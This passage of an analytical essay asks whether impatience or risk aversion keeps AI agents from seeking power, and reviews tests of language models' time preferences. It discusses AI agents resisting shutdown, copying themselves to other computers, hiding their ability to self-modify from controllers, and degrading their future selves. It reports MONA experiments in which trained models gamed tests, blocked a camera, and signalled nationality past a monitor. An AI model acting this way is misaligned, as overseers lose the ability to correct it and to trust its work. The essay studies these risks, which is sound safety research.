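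These cases support changing a plan when tastes or circumstances change. They do not justify the change of plan in the 16/30 example, where the agent learns nothing between Monday and Tuesday. Its best defence is that exploiters are rare, but the agent in Laibson's example trades from 2.5, 2 and 1.5 to 3, 2 and 1 and does worse by the standards of all its selves, even though nobody exploits it. This seems a stronger argument against a sliding schedule than the money pump, whether or not we call the agent irrational.

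### Freezing today's weights

People can do little about their own discounting except bind themselves, but a program might be able to change its schedule. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an AGI with weights of 1/(1+t) could replace them with

1/(1+t+m)

where t is still the delay from the present and m is the number of periods since the change. As a reward gets closer, t falls by one each period and m rises by one, so the reward's weight never changes. This turns a sliding schedule into a fixed-date one, so an agent that makes the change on Monday refuses to swap back on Tuesday. For this one choice, the change is worth as much to it as a binding commitment, and it also covers every later choice.

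The agent becomes steadily more patient. After m periods, waiting one more period for a reward reduces its value by a fraction 1/(2+m). This fraction falls from a half at the start to about a thousandth after a thousand periods.

| Periods since the change (m) | Value lost by waiting one period | Value of a reward 100 periods away, relative to one now | Value of a reward 1,000 periods away, relative to one now |
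|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.50 |

At any point, a reward loses half its value over a delay of 1+m periods. An agent that kept its sliding schedule would always stay in the top row. abramdemski (2012) had already predicted in *A hypothesis concerning discounting* that a hyperbolic agent able to modify itself perfectly would fix its discount curve to one date and discount less and less steeply for the rest of its life.

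The agent's original preferences already included this patience. On the first day it cared very little about period 1,000, but it valued a reward in period 1,001 at 99.9% of one in period 1,000. Freezing the weights makes it act on that judgement when period 1,000 arrives. A designer who chose a steep schedule to keep an agent from pursuing long-term aims, such as gaining power, therefore could not count on that schedule to last.

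Ahmed agrees that a schedule of this form cannot be exploited, but finds it hard to justify letting how long someone has already lived affect how much they care about next week. This objection has force if the starting date is merely the day the agent happened to rewrite itself, but much less if the agent discounts because of an unknown hazard. An agent that started with weights of 1/(1+t) because of such a hazard would reach exactly the weights in the table by updating its beliefs as it survived, without rewriting itself.

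Freezing can also remove something the agent values. Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, imagines an agent with two kinds of reward, one discounted much faster than the other. If the discount factors are 0.5 and 0.99 per period, then ten periods after freezing, the faster-discounted reward has only about a thousandth of its original weight relative to the other. The agent has in effect given up all its short-term pleasures. Armstrong considers using the same factor for both, but this would give short-term pleasures a much larger role in long-term plans than they had before. He also suggests designing a new reward that reproduces the agent's typical behaviour more efficiently.

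Vanessa Kosoy replied that an agent designing its successor seems right, by definition, to freeze its current standards, because it does best by those standards if the successor shares them. This is a good prediction of what the agent would do, but it doesn't settle Armstrong's question of how to resolve a human's inconsistency, since a human's later selves may have claims of their own.

The prediction need not conflict with Hibbard's proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that under some usual assumptions, agents able to modify their utility functions will not choose to. The usual explanation is that an agent with new goals would make less progress towards the old ones. An exponential agent can keep its preferences by leaving its program alone, but an agent with a sliding hyperbola must change its program to keep the preferences it has today.

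### Reasons an agent might not rewrite itself

Only a sophisticated agent has a motive to freeze its weights, because a naive one sees nothing to fix. The agents that are easiest to exploit are therefore the least likely to protect themselves. Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why even an agent that understands the problem might not rewrite itself, at least at first.

The agent may not rewrite itself because its designers have made it unable to. This is the simplest reason and the one most under human control. However, blocking self-modification removes only one way of avoiding reversals, and the agent would still gain from finding another.

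Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that the agent might bind its future self by other means, such as reducing that self's intelligence, resources or information, so that it would trust the old plan over its own damaged judgement. They acknowledge that this is dangerous, and that it fails if there are too many possible futures to plan for. It is more plausible for an agent that cannot edit its formula, since one that could do so safely would have little reason to try it. A ban on self-modification could therefore encourage stranger forms of commitment.

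The agent might also dislike changing its own preferences, or accept that its goals conflict. Miller and Yampolskiy compare such an agent to someone who wants to marry a very charitable person but would not enjoy being neglected in favour of strangers. The neglected spouse might not want to stop minding, even if they could. An agent could dislike changing its preferences in this way, but nothing about hyperbolic discounting makes that likely, and the dislike would have to outweigh the gain from all the plans the agent could keep after changing them.

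An agent under human control might wait to modify itself, so as not to reveal that it can. But if it waits, a later self will make the change and freeze its own weights, a drawback that Miller and Yampolskiy do not discuss. If the agent in the 16/30 example waits until Tuesday, it will freeze Tuesday's weights and take the 16. Each self therefore has a reason to act before the next one can, though fear of being shut down could still outweigh that reason.

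Rewriting may also take time or resources. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AGI racing to capture as much of an expanding universe as it can, for which even a few nanoseconds of delay would mean a permanent loss. This would justify putting off the rewrite for a while, but not forever. A more ordinary loss could delay it indefinitely. Suppose that rewriting uses 1 unit of resources whenever the agent does it, and that the agent currently counts a loss of 1 unit next period as 0.5 and each period of delay as a loss of 0.3. Rewriting now is a loss of 1, while rewriting next period counts as 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so the agent waits. If it always believes it will rewrite itself next period, it never will. An agent's inconsistency could thus keep it from fixing that inconsistency, even if it correctly predicted its reversals about everything else.

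Their last reason comes from physics. Less time passes for an agent that travels close to the speed of light or stays near a black hole, so m depends on which clock the agent uses. If one copy of an agent had counted 100 periods since the change and a travelling copy had counted 10, waiting one more period would reduce a reward's value by 1% for the first copy and 8.3% for the second. The agent could avoid most of this difficulty by specifying a clock when it rewrites its schedule, and the effect is negligible for agents that stay on Earth.

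None of the six reasons gives a sophisticated agent much cause to keep a sliding schedule permanently if it can change the schedule easily and safely. It is less clear how often agents will face this choice. Miller and Yampolskiy think that if an AGI's preferences emerged unpredictably from its code, they would almost certainly be inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. But the number of possible formulas is weak evidence of which ones training tends to produce.

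## Whether impatience keeps an agent from seeking power

Gaining power usually takes time, and most of the benefits come later, so an agent that cared very little about later rewards might ignore a slow scheme for gaining power and get on with its task. Contributors to AI safety forums have suggested building such agents. In one version, designers give the agent's utility a short *half-life*, the delay over which a reward loses half its value, and lengthen it as they come to trust the agent. In another, from the forum post *Can time preferences make AI safe?*, an oracle (a system that only answers questions) gets no utility from anything that happens after a set date.

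### How long a scheme has to take

Suppose an agent can either take one unit of reward now or spend its effort on gaining power, which would bring it G units after a delay T. If it discounts exponentially with half-life h, the G units are worth G × 2^(−T/h) today. It turns the scheme down when this is less than 1, which means when

T > h log₂ G

A hyperbolic agent with weights 1/(1+t/h) also values a reward at one half after a delay of h. For this agent, however, the G units are worth G/(1+T/h), so it turns the scheme down only when

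T > h(G − 1)

The table shows both limits for a half-life of one week. The last row uses a rough estimate from a forum of what control of the Earth's matter would be worth to an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips.

| Gain from power (G) | Longest scheme an exponential agent accepts | Longest scheme a hyperbolic agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 1,000 | 10 weeks | 19 years |
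| 1 million | 20 weeks | 19,000 years |
| 10^30 | 100 weeks | about 2 × 10^28 years |

An exponential agent and a hyperbolic agent might both value a reward one week away at half of what it would be worth now. The value then halves with each further week of delay for the exponential agent, but for the hyperbolic agent the next halving takes two weeks and the one after that takes four. A declining rate therefore gives much weaker protection against power-seeking than a constant one.

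Averaging over uncertain rates weakens the protection in the same way. An agent that discounts with a half-life of one week will wait at most ten weeks for a thousandfold gain. If it instead gives 99% weight to that half-life and 1% to a half-life of one year, and averages the discount factors as Weitzman did, it will wait up to 3.3 years.

The difference is even larger if power brings a higher income instead of a single payment. Suppose the agent earns one unit a week, but could give up that income while it seeks power and earn 1,000 units a week once it succeeds. The exponential agent would still wait at most ten weeks, while a hyperbolic agent that looked 100 years ahead would accept a scheme that took 99 years.

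The longest scheme a hyperbolic agent will accept also depends on when the scheme would start. With a half-life of one hour and a thousandfold gain, the agent refuses to start a scheme today if it would take more than six weeks, but approves of starting tomorrow even if it would take 2.8 years. An exponential agent's limit is ten hours whenever the scheme would start. On a fixed-date schedule, the hyperbolic agent keeps its preference and starts tomorrow. On a sliding schedule, a naive agent refuses again tomorrow and keeps postponing, so the inconsistency that makes it exploitable also makes it safer here. A sophisticated agent could bind itself to start, or rewrite its schedule as the previous section described.

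These limits assume that the agent must give up a full unit of reward to pursue the scheme. If it had to give up only a hundredth of a unit, the limits for a one-week half-life and a thousandfold gain would rise to about 17 weeks for the exponential agent and 1,900 years for the hyperbolic one. If the scheme required no sacrifice, neither agent would have a reason to refuse, however long it took.

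The oracle with an end date is different because it has no use for power that arrives after the date, however great the gain. It would still accept any profitable scheme that finished in time. *Can time preferences make AI safe?* adds that the oracle might tell people about a deceptive strategy that was too slow to benefit it. Because the date is fixed, the oracle would also keep to its plans. The post suggests timing the cutoff with a physical process that the system cannot alter, such as radioactive decay, since an oracle whose utility depended on a clock's reading would gain by stopping the clock.

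### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Impatience is only worth its drawbacks if agents would otherwise tend to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gave the first formal theory of this tendency. It defines the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, being shut down has a power of 1/2, while being able to choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3.

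They then ask which actions are best for most reward functions. To define "most", they take any reward function and reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way. An action tends to be optimal if it is best in at least as many of these versions as the alternative.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves some results for every discount factor γ. One is that keeping options open tends to be optimal when the futures it allows include a copy of the futures the other action allows, with the states relabelled, but few environments are that symmetrical. The paper's more widely applicable theorem covers only γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future. This agent tends to choose the larger of two similar sets of long-run outcomes. Shutdown is a single permanent outcome, so the agent tends to avoid it. With the rules of Pac-Man but an arbitrary reward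 function, staying alive is usually best because it leaves thousands of outcomes available.

Turner and colleagues also prove that power changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1. They only conjecture that agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

A simple example shows what happens at lower values of γ. Suppose an agent can shut down permanently or keep running. If it keeps running, it passes through k states without any choice and then settles in whichever of 99 others has the highest reward. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The reward averages 0.5 in the states along the way and 0.99 in the final state, which gets a share γ^k of the total weight. Continuing to run is therefore better than shutting down for a share 0.5 + 0.49γ^k of reward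 functions.

| Discount factor | Choice is 1 step away | 10 steps away | 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 94% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 94% | 68% |
| Approaching 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Impatience weakens the tendency to avoid shutdown, especially when the extra options are further away, but the share of cases in which avoiding shutdown is optimal never falls below 50%. An agent with γ = 0 has no general reason either to resist shutdown or to accept it. Turner and colleagues find the same in their own example, where at γ = 0 the action that leaves more options is no more likely to be optimal than the one that leaves fewer.

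These results concern agents that choose perfectly. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extends them to any decision procedure, perfect or not, that designers can easily redirect towards different goals. He also shows that the tendency to seek power gets stronger as more power is at stake.

### Whether counting goals predicts behaviour

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems do not show that AI is likely to be catastrophic. That would require showing that many kinds of agents want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it, which is a much stronger claim than that they tend to avoid shutdown. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things.

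He also proposes reversing the theorems' conclusion by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If the network is big enough, most reward functions favour going there. One could accept this, in which case the danger has an easy fix, or argue that a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland much like shutdown. The second response seems more plausible, but it means that counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. The percentages in the table would be probabilities only if training picked reward functions at random.

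Thorstad argues that training is far from random. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could not easily have had values that favoured robbing her, and thinking of more crimes does not make them more likely to commit one. He reports that GPT-4o, told that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up research. The refusal shows that it understood the moral objection, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would act if it could gain power unobserved.

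In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the claim that power is useful for most goals. Earlier theorems assumed that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards. Tarsney instead lets an agent have any utility function over a finite set of final outcomes, draws that function at random without favouring any outcome, and proves the claim in this setting. But he also proves that neither power nor any other generally useful goal can rank every pair of options. Without knowing an agent's goals, we often cannot say which of its options gives it more power, so the result may be of little use for predicting its behaviour. It is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

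This suggests that impatience could help most when such power takes years to gain, because an agent with a half-life of one week would have almost no chance of getting it soon enough to care. If the agent could gain that power in a day, its impatience would make little difference. Thorstad's criticism lowers the estimated danger from an agent we know nothing else about, but it doesn't show that a particular agent that already has a dangerous goal is safe.

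### Fast routes and slow harms

If an agent discounts rewards with a half-life of one week, a reward that arrives in an hour keeps 99.6% of its value. Discounting at this rate therefore gives no protection against an agent that can gain power quickly, such as by copying itself to other computers or taking over an account. A shorter half-life would help only if it were much shorter than the time the fastest route to power takes, which designers may not know.

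Resisting shutdown is often a quick route of this kind. Suppose the agent earns a steady reward and learns that its operators will switch it off tomorrow. With a half-life of one week, 91% of the value it expects lies beyond that first day, so it has a strong motive to stop them. With a half-life of one hour, almost none of it does. Impatience makes an agent easier to shut down if it gets many half-lives of notice, but not if operators need to switch it off immediately.

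Slow schemes can also become attractive if power grows quickly. An exponential agent gains by waiting whenever its power doubles faster than rewards lose half their value. If rewards lose half their value every week, its power would have to more than double every week, which few schemes could sustain. A hyperbolic agent's discount rate eventually falls below any constant growth rate. If its power doubled every year, it would reject schemes that took less than about nine years but accept longer ones, as long as the growth continued.

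An agent may also gain power without planning to. If controlling more computers lets it finish more work this hour, it will take control of them for that reason and still have them next month. Short plans can build power as effectively as one long plan when the same actions bring reward now and power later.

An impatient agent could also produce a patient successor without changing its own preferences. Suppose an agent cares only about the next five minutes and writes another program. It cares only about what that program does in those five minutes, so it has no reason to make the program impatient unless patience would change what happens in that time.

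Impatience also makes an agent give less weight to future harm to people. With a half-life of one week, an exponential agent will take a gain now that causes a harm 1,000 times as large, if the harm comes more than ten weeks later. A hyperbolic agent would refuse that trade if the harm came within 19 years. The exponential agent's ten-week limit also applies to a thousandfold gain from power, so the steep constant rate that best protects against slow schemes also protects least against slow harms.

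The same discounting also discourages useful work that takes a long time. A research project that yields its reward after ten weeks is worth a thousandth of its full value to the exponential agent, so the agent will prefer almost any quicker reward. Designers could reward progress along the way, but then someone has to judge whether each step is useful before its results are known.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

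*MONA* takes this approach, keeping γ at zero in training and relying on an overseer to judge where each action will lead. Its main theorem shows that an agent could gain by controlling any later state or reward under ordinary reinforcement learning, but only the current state, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval under MONA. The agent could still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action, but not by preparing to cheat later.

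The researchers tested this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so it earned a high measured reward even though its code did not pass the better tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

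In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not catch this. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

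The third setting directly tested the effect of horizon length. An agent on a grid earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected the box in the hole. By blocking the camera, the agent could push in a second box and earn another point. Agents that optimised over long horizons learned to do this, while the fully short-sighted MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task. Even with large errors, at some horizons the agent completed the task without learning to block the camera.

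Approval must reflect whether a plan looks good in advance. When the researchers based approval on how a fixed copy of the model would later decide the loan, the agent learned to signal nationality again. This rules out many easy ways to automate approval.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that just returns the expected answers. It may stop an agent from learning good strategies that its overseers don't understand, such as move 37, with which the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts in 2016. The researchers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because their risks were still limited. It also doesn't guarantee that the trained model is short-sighted, since the model could acquire long-term goals in other ways. Still, MONA handles long tasks and delayed harm better than plain impatience does, as long as the overseer can foresee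 them.

### Paying risk-averse agents

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, proposes changing an agent's attitude to risk instead of its attitude to time. If a misaligned agent valued resources in proportion to their amount and had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it would cooperate only in return for more than half of the universe. An agent that valued each extra unit of resources less than the last might cooperate in return for a small amount that it was likely to receive.

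Forethought recommends a utility function of the form

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the agent's wealth and α measures its aversion to risk. Utility can never exceed 1, so even unlimited wealth has a bounded value. Suppose α is 0.01 per dollar, a takeover has a 50% chance of success, and failure leaves the agent with nothing. If the agent thinks there is a 51% chance that people will honour a promise to pay it x dollars, it prefers to cooperate when

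0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

An offer of $394 is enough, which is about ten cents a day if the agent discounts future pay at 10% a year. With α at one millionth, the agent would need $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Forethought thinks that could still be worth paying for very capable work.

Impatience makes this arrangement more expensive. With a half-life of one week, a steady wage would have to be about $39 a day to have a present value of $394. Forethought suggests paying for safety research later, once people can judge its quality, and calculates that a payment delayed by five years would have to be $633 at a 10% discount rate. With a half-life of one week, no existing sum of money would be enough for that delayed payment. Impatience may make payment unnecessary when a takeover would be slow, but when a takeover would be quick, it mainly raises the amount required.

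The proposal works only if the agent thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover, so it fails for an agent that is almost certain to win. It also fails if the agent is too risk-averse, because such an agent would rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a larger but less certain payment. Unlike sliding hyperbolic discounting, this utility function gives an agent no obvious reason to rewrite itself. It satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, and the usual money pumps do not work against it.

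Current models are much less risk-averse than this. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that at the lowest stakes, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% of a gamble's expected value to avoid the risk. They would give up about 15% when the expected value is $10 million. GPT 5.6 Sol would give up nothing at $10 and about 8% at the highest stakes. A 15% reduction on an even chance of $20 million would imply an α of about 3 × 10^(−8), and the payment in Forethought's example would then be about $130 million.

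Training can make models more risk-averse, at least in hypothetical choices. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to behave as if they had always been given a written description of an agent with α = 0.01. The two Gemma models nearly matched copies that were actually given the description, while the two Qwen models improved less on the standard questions. When the researchers changed the format, for instance by having the model act through a software tool, the best Qwen models chose as intended 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on sample gambles. On Gemma, direct training did as well or better. None of these experiments gave an agent a real opportunity to take power, and Forethought itself considers the main uncertainty to be whether results from small gambles would carry over to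 that situation.

As a side effect, the training made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards in a standard set of questions, while their stated interest in power changed only slightly. The experiment was not designed to test whether impatience reduces power-seeking, and answers may not match behaviour, but the results show no sign of a large reduction. If the models really had become more impatient, paying them would also have become more expensive.

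## What tests of language models show about their time preferences

Designers need a way to check how patient an agent is after training. Researchers have borrowed a method from psychology to test this in language models. They ask a model to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and vary the amounts until its choice changes.

### From choices to a discount curve

Suppose a model prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in six months, but waits if the later sum is $1,300. Its *indifference point*, the later sum it values exactly as much as $1,000 now, is somewhere between $1,200 and $1,300. If it is $1,250, the model's discount factor for six months is 1,000/1,250, or 0.8. A single indifference point fits exponential and hyperbolic discounting equally well, so researchers have to ask about longer delays too to tell the two apart.

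| Delay | Indifference point with exponential discounting | Indifference point with hyperbolic discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| 1 year | $1,563 | $1,500 |
| 2 years | $2,441 | $2,000 |
| 5 years | $9,313 | $3,500 |

The two schedules are $63 apart at one year but nearly $6,000 apart at five. The hyperbolic column rises by $250 every six months, which is simple interest, while the exponential column follows compound interest. A model whose answers rose by a fixed sum for each month of waiting would therefore produce an exactly hyperbolic discount curve.

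### Whether the curve is hyperbolic

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now, then fitted hyperbolic and exponential discount curves. The hyperbola closely matched the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the exponential matched them poorly. As models got larger, the hyperbola fitted better and the exponential fitted worse. This trend applies only to models whose choices gave a consistent curve, because the main analysis left out the others.

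Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models give considerable weight to the future, but the shape of a discount curve does not determine how much weight it gives. For example, a steep hyperbolic curve can give the next five years less weight than a gentle exponential one.

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, asked 16 models to choose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They asked each model each question 20 times, swapped the order of the options in half the trials, and found the annual interest rate that best matched the answers. The overall rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows the rates at each delay for six of the models. Its last row shows how GPT-4o's rate would fall with longer delays if it discounted hyperbolically from its one-month rate.

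| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| *Hyperbola with GPT-4o's one-month rate* | 12.7% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.9% |

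These are average rates from now to each date, and under hyperbolic discounting they should fall with each later date. But in 12 of the 16 models, the five-year rate was higher than the one-year rate. GPT-4o's rate halved within six months, much faster than it would under hyperbolic discounting, and then stayed almost level.

Fish and colleagues suggest that the high one-month rates could come from the inconvenience of switching to a later payment. GPT-4o's one-month rate means that it required about $1.06 extra on $100 to wait a month, when 6% a year would have given 50 cents. A fixed cost of about 56 cents for switching would explain the difference, and it would hardly matter over five years, when 6% a year adds $35. Gemini 3 Pro Preview is the best candidate for a declining rate, since its rate never rises. In one trial it chose $100 now over $105 in a month. Its stated reasons were that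 the user might need the cash, that the payment might never arrive, and that $5 was too little for the bother of waiting. The second reason is a hazard rate and the third is a fixed cost, so even this decline may have little to do with a preference for having things sooner.

The two studies therefore disagree about GPT-4o, but they used different amounts of money and asked different questions. Mazeika and colleagues asked which outcome the model itself would prefer and allowed only a one-letter answer, whereas Fish and colleagues asked for a reasoned choice on a user's behalf. A model that has no room to work out compound interest may use something like simple interest instead, which would make its discounting look hyperbolic. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving one model the same amounts in both formats.

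### Whether models can handle the question

Fish and colleagues tested whether models can apply a given discount rate, since a measured rate means little if they can't. They told each model which annual rate the user wanted, from 1% to 20%, and offered sums just above and just below the correct cutoff. The 15 models that took this test chose correctly 94% to 100% of the time, with GPT-4o at 98%. The researchers also tried giving the models one of 36 names for the user instead of a rate. The names had no significant effect, and differences between models explained 97.9% of the variation in rates.

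Smaller models do much worse. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave several open models, most with 4 to 8 billion parameters, choices between sums of up to $85 with delays of up to 180 days. They estimated how the chance of waiting depended on the delay and on the *premium*, the percentage by which the later sum exceeded the sooner one. Anyone who discounts the future should require a larger premium for a longer wait. Most of the models showed no such pattern, and Qwen3-4B seemed to require a smaller premium for a longer wait. Qwen3-8B came closest to normal discounting, although its indifference points moved when the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

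Reasoning made models more consistent in Tak and colleagues' other tests, such as choices between gambles, so their failure on questions about time is not just a general failure to reason. But the time choices may also have been too easy for a patient model. In one of the two sets of questions, the later sum was always at least 17% larger and the extra wait was never more than six weeks. A model that discounted at 5% a year, or even at 100%, should have waited every time, so its answers would not show how it trades delay against money.

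A test with deadlines gives clearer evidence of confusion. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that offered models a choice between an investment paying $20,000 in six months and one paying at least $100,000 in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline between one and five years away, which only the six-month investment could meet. A small Qwen model still chose the ten-year investment about half the time. The order of the options largely determined its answer, and raising the later payment to $500,000 made almost no difference.

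Of the 30 models in this test, only leading commercial ones, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose coherently at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so by following a simple either-or rule that broke down at longer horizons. These results fit the trend in the other studies, where Mazeika and colleagues found more consistent preferences in larger models and Fish and colleagues found more consistent rates in newer ones. Claims about a model's patience are therefore worth considering only for fairly capable models.

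### How patient the models are

The answers also depend heavily on the test. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices. Each choice was between 20 cents in four weeks and an amount in one week, which fell from 20 cents to 13 over the list. Each model had to name the first choice at which it would wait for the later reward.

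One model switched to the later reward only when the sooner one had fallen to 14 cents, which implies a discount rate of roughly 500% to 620% a year. But the list can't distinguish between ordinary discount rates, because a model that switches at 19 cents could have any rate from zero to 89% a year. The rates of all 16 models in *EconEvals* fall within that range, so they could all have given that answer.

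Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave language models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money now and money later. They fitted the hyperbola 1/(1+kt), with t in days, and found values of k between an eighth and a third of the 0.013 typical of people. The table converts these results into the delay over which a reward loses half its value, assuming a constant rate for the first and last rows.

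| Who answered | Sums involved | Delay that halves a reward's value |
|---|---|---|
| 16 models in *EconEvals* | $100 or more | 6 to 18 years |
| Models in Rios-Sialer and colleagues' questionnaire | Not more than a typical psychology questionnaire | 8 to 20 months |
| People in the same comparison | The same | 11 weeks |
| The least patient answer quoted above | 20 cents | 6 to 7 weeks |

Part of the gap between the rows may come from the size of the sums. The questionnaire's sums are all under $100, and people discount small sums more steeply than large ones, which models may have learned to do too. The rows also cover different models. Even so, no answer implies a half-life close to the one week that gave an exponential agent some protection against slow schemes for gaining power, so a designer who wanted that much impatience would have to train for it.

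More patient models do not seem to favor power more, at least in their stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. Larger models, whose choices looked more hyperbolic, ranked outcomes involving coercive power lower than smaller models did. Models moderately favored other kinds of power, regardless of size.

Instructions can also shift the answers. Mazyaki and colleagues told each model to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both built to reason step by step, shifted strongly in the instructed direction. GPT-4o gave more impatient answers when told to be future-oriented, and two other models gave the same answer regardless of the prompt. The two responsive models also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in an imagined national disaster. They gave patient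 answers when told to act as an AI, which Mazyaki and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models see themselves as future-oriented, though it could equally be a guess about how an AI is supposed to behave.

### Looking for the preference inside the network

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked inside the small Qwen model for the source of these choices. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers, called *activations*, into another. They first trained simple classifiers to predict from the activations whether the model was leaning towards a short-term or a long-term option. The best classifier, which used the activations at layer 26, was right 99.2% of the time.

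A classifier can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also tested what affects the model's choice. They copied activations from a run in which the model chose one option into a run in which it chose the other, and checked whether the choice in the second run changed. This method and two others pointed to layers 17 to 35, roughly the upper half of the network, with a particularly strong effect at layer 24. The preference became clear where the user's turn ends and the model's begins.

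Finally, they pushed the model's activations in the direction that the classifiers associated with long-term choices. The strongest usable push, at layer 22, multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, which would raise a 50% chance to 77%. Stronger pushes damaged the model's text. Pushing the other way made answers more short-term. In free writing, the pushes shifted the model's focus between immediate emergencies and long-term strategy. Pushing at layer 26, where the classifier worked best, had less effect.

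This is good evidence that something inside the model systematically affects its answers about time. It is weaker evidence of a dedicated mechanism for patience, because half a network is a large area, and the researchers could also use the same layers to read how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far, which is unrelated. The same model also chose by position when it had a deadline, so an internal signal for long or short horizons evidently does not guarantee sensible decisions about them.

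### What answers about money leave open

Ramsey's distinction between discounting money and discounting enjoyment applies to these tests. A model that chooses well for a user should compare sums of money at the interest rate available to that user, however impatient the user is. The rates of 4% to 5% that several models gave in *EconEvals* are close to ordinary returns on savings, so they may reflect what the models know about interest rates rather than how they value time. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked models to explain their choices, only Grok calculated with a discount rate.

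Other answers may imitate people. The model that held out until 14 cents initially said that the difference had become large enough to justify waiting. When asked how it knew, it replied that it had no preferences or use for money and had relied on "a model of common human decision-making". This explanation is plausible because language models are trained on much writing about human impatience, though models' explanations of their answers can be wrong. Gemini and Qwen models often declined to choose.

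Patience about money may not carry over to other things either. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) cites one study in which models valued travel time much as people do, and another in which models differed widely when trading waiting time against money.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether models' answers match their actions. Fish and colleagues found that their test of how models trade efficiency against equality matched independent measurements of the models' political leanings. They had no such check for patience, and they call it an open question whether the interest rates would hold in other contexts. They mention an earlier experiment by Deng and colleagues in which two models bargained with each other and seemed to have some kind of internal discount factor. Bargaining is closer to action than a questionnaire is, but that analysis was preliminary. None of these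 studies measures the kind of choice an agent faces when it works on a task for days, such as whether to spend an hour on tests that will only be useful next week.

Training that doesn't target time preferences can also change a model's answers. Dhoot and colleagues trained four models to be risk-averse, which made all four choose immediate rewards more often. A discount rate measured before such training may therefore not apply afterwards.

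### Reversals and reasoning about later models

Apparently no one has published a test of whether a language model abandons its own plan as a date approaches. Tak and colleagues asked questions that could have revealed a related pattern. They offered pairs such as $20 today or $25 in two weeks, and $20 in two weeks or $25 in four. A model that chose the $20 from the first pair and the $25 from the second would have a declining discount rate, but the researchers do not report this comparison. Even that result would come from choices made on a single date, so it could not show whether the model's discount schedule moves forward with time or stays tied to fixed dates.

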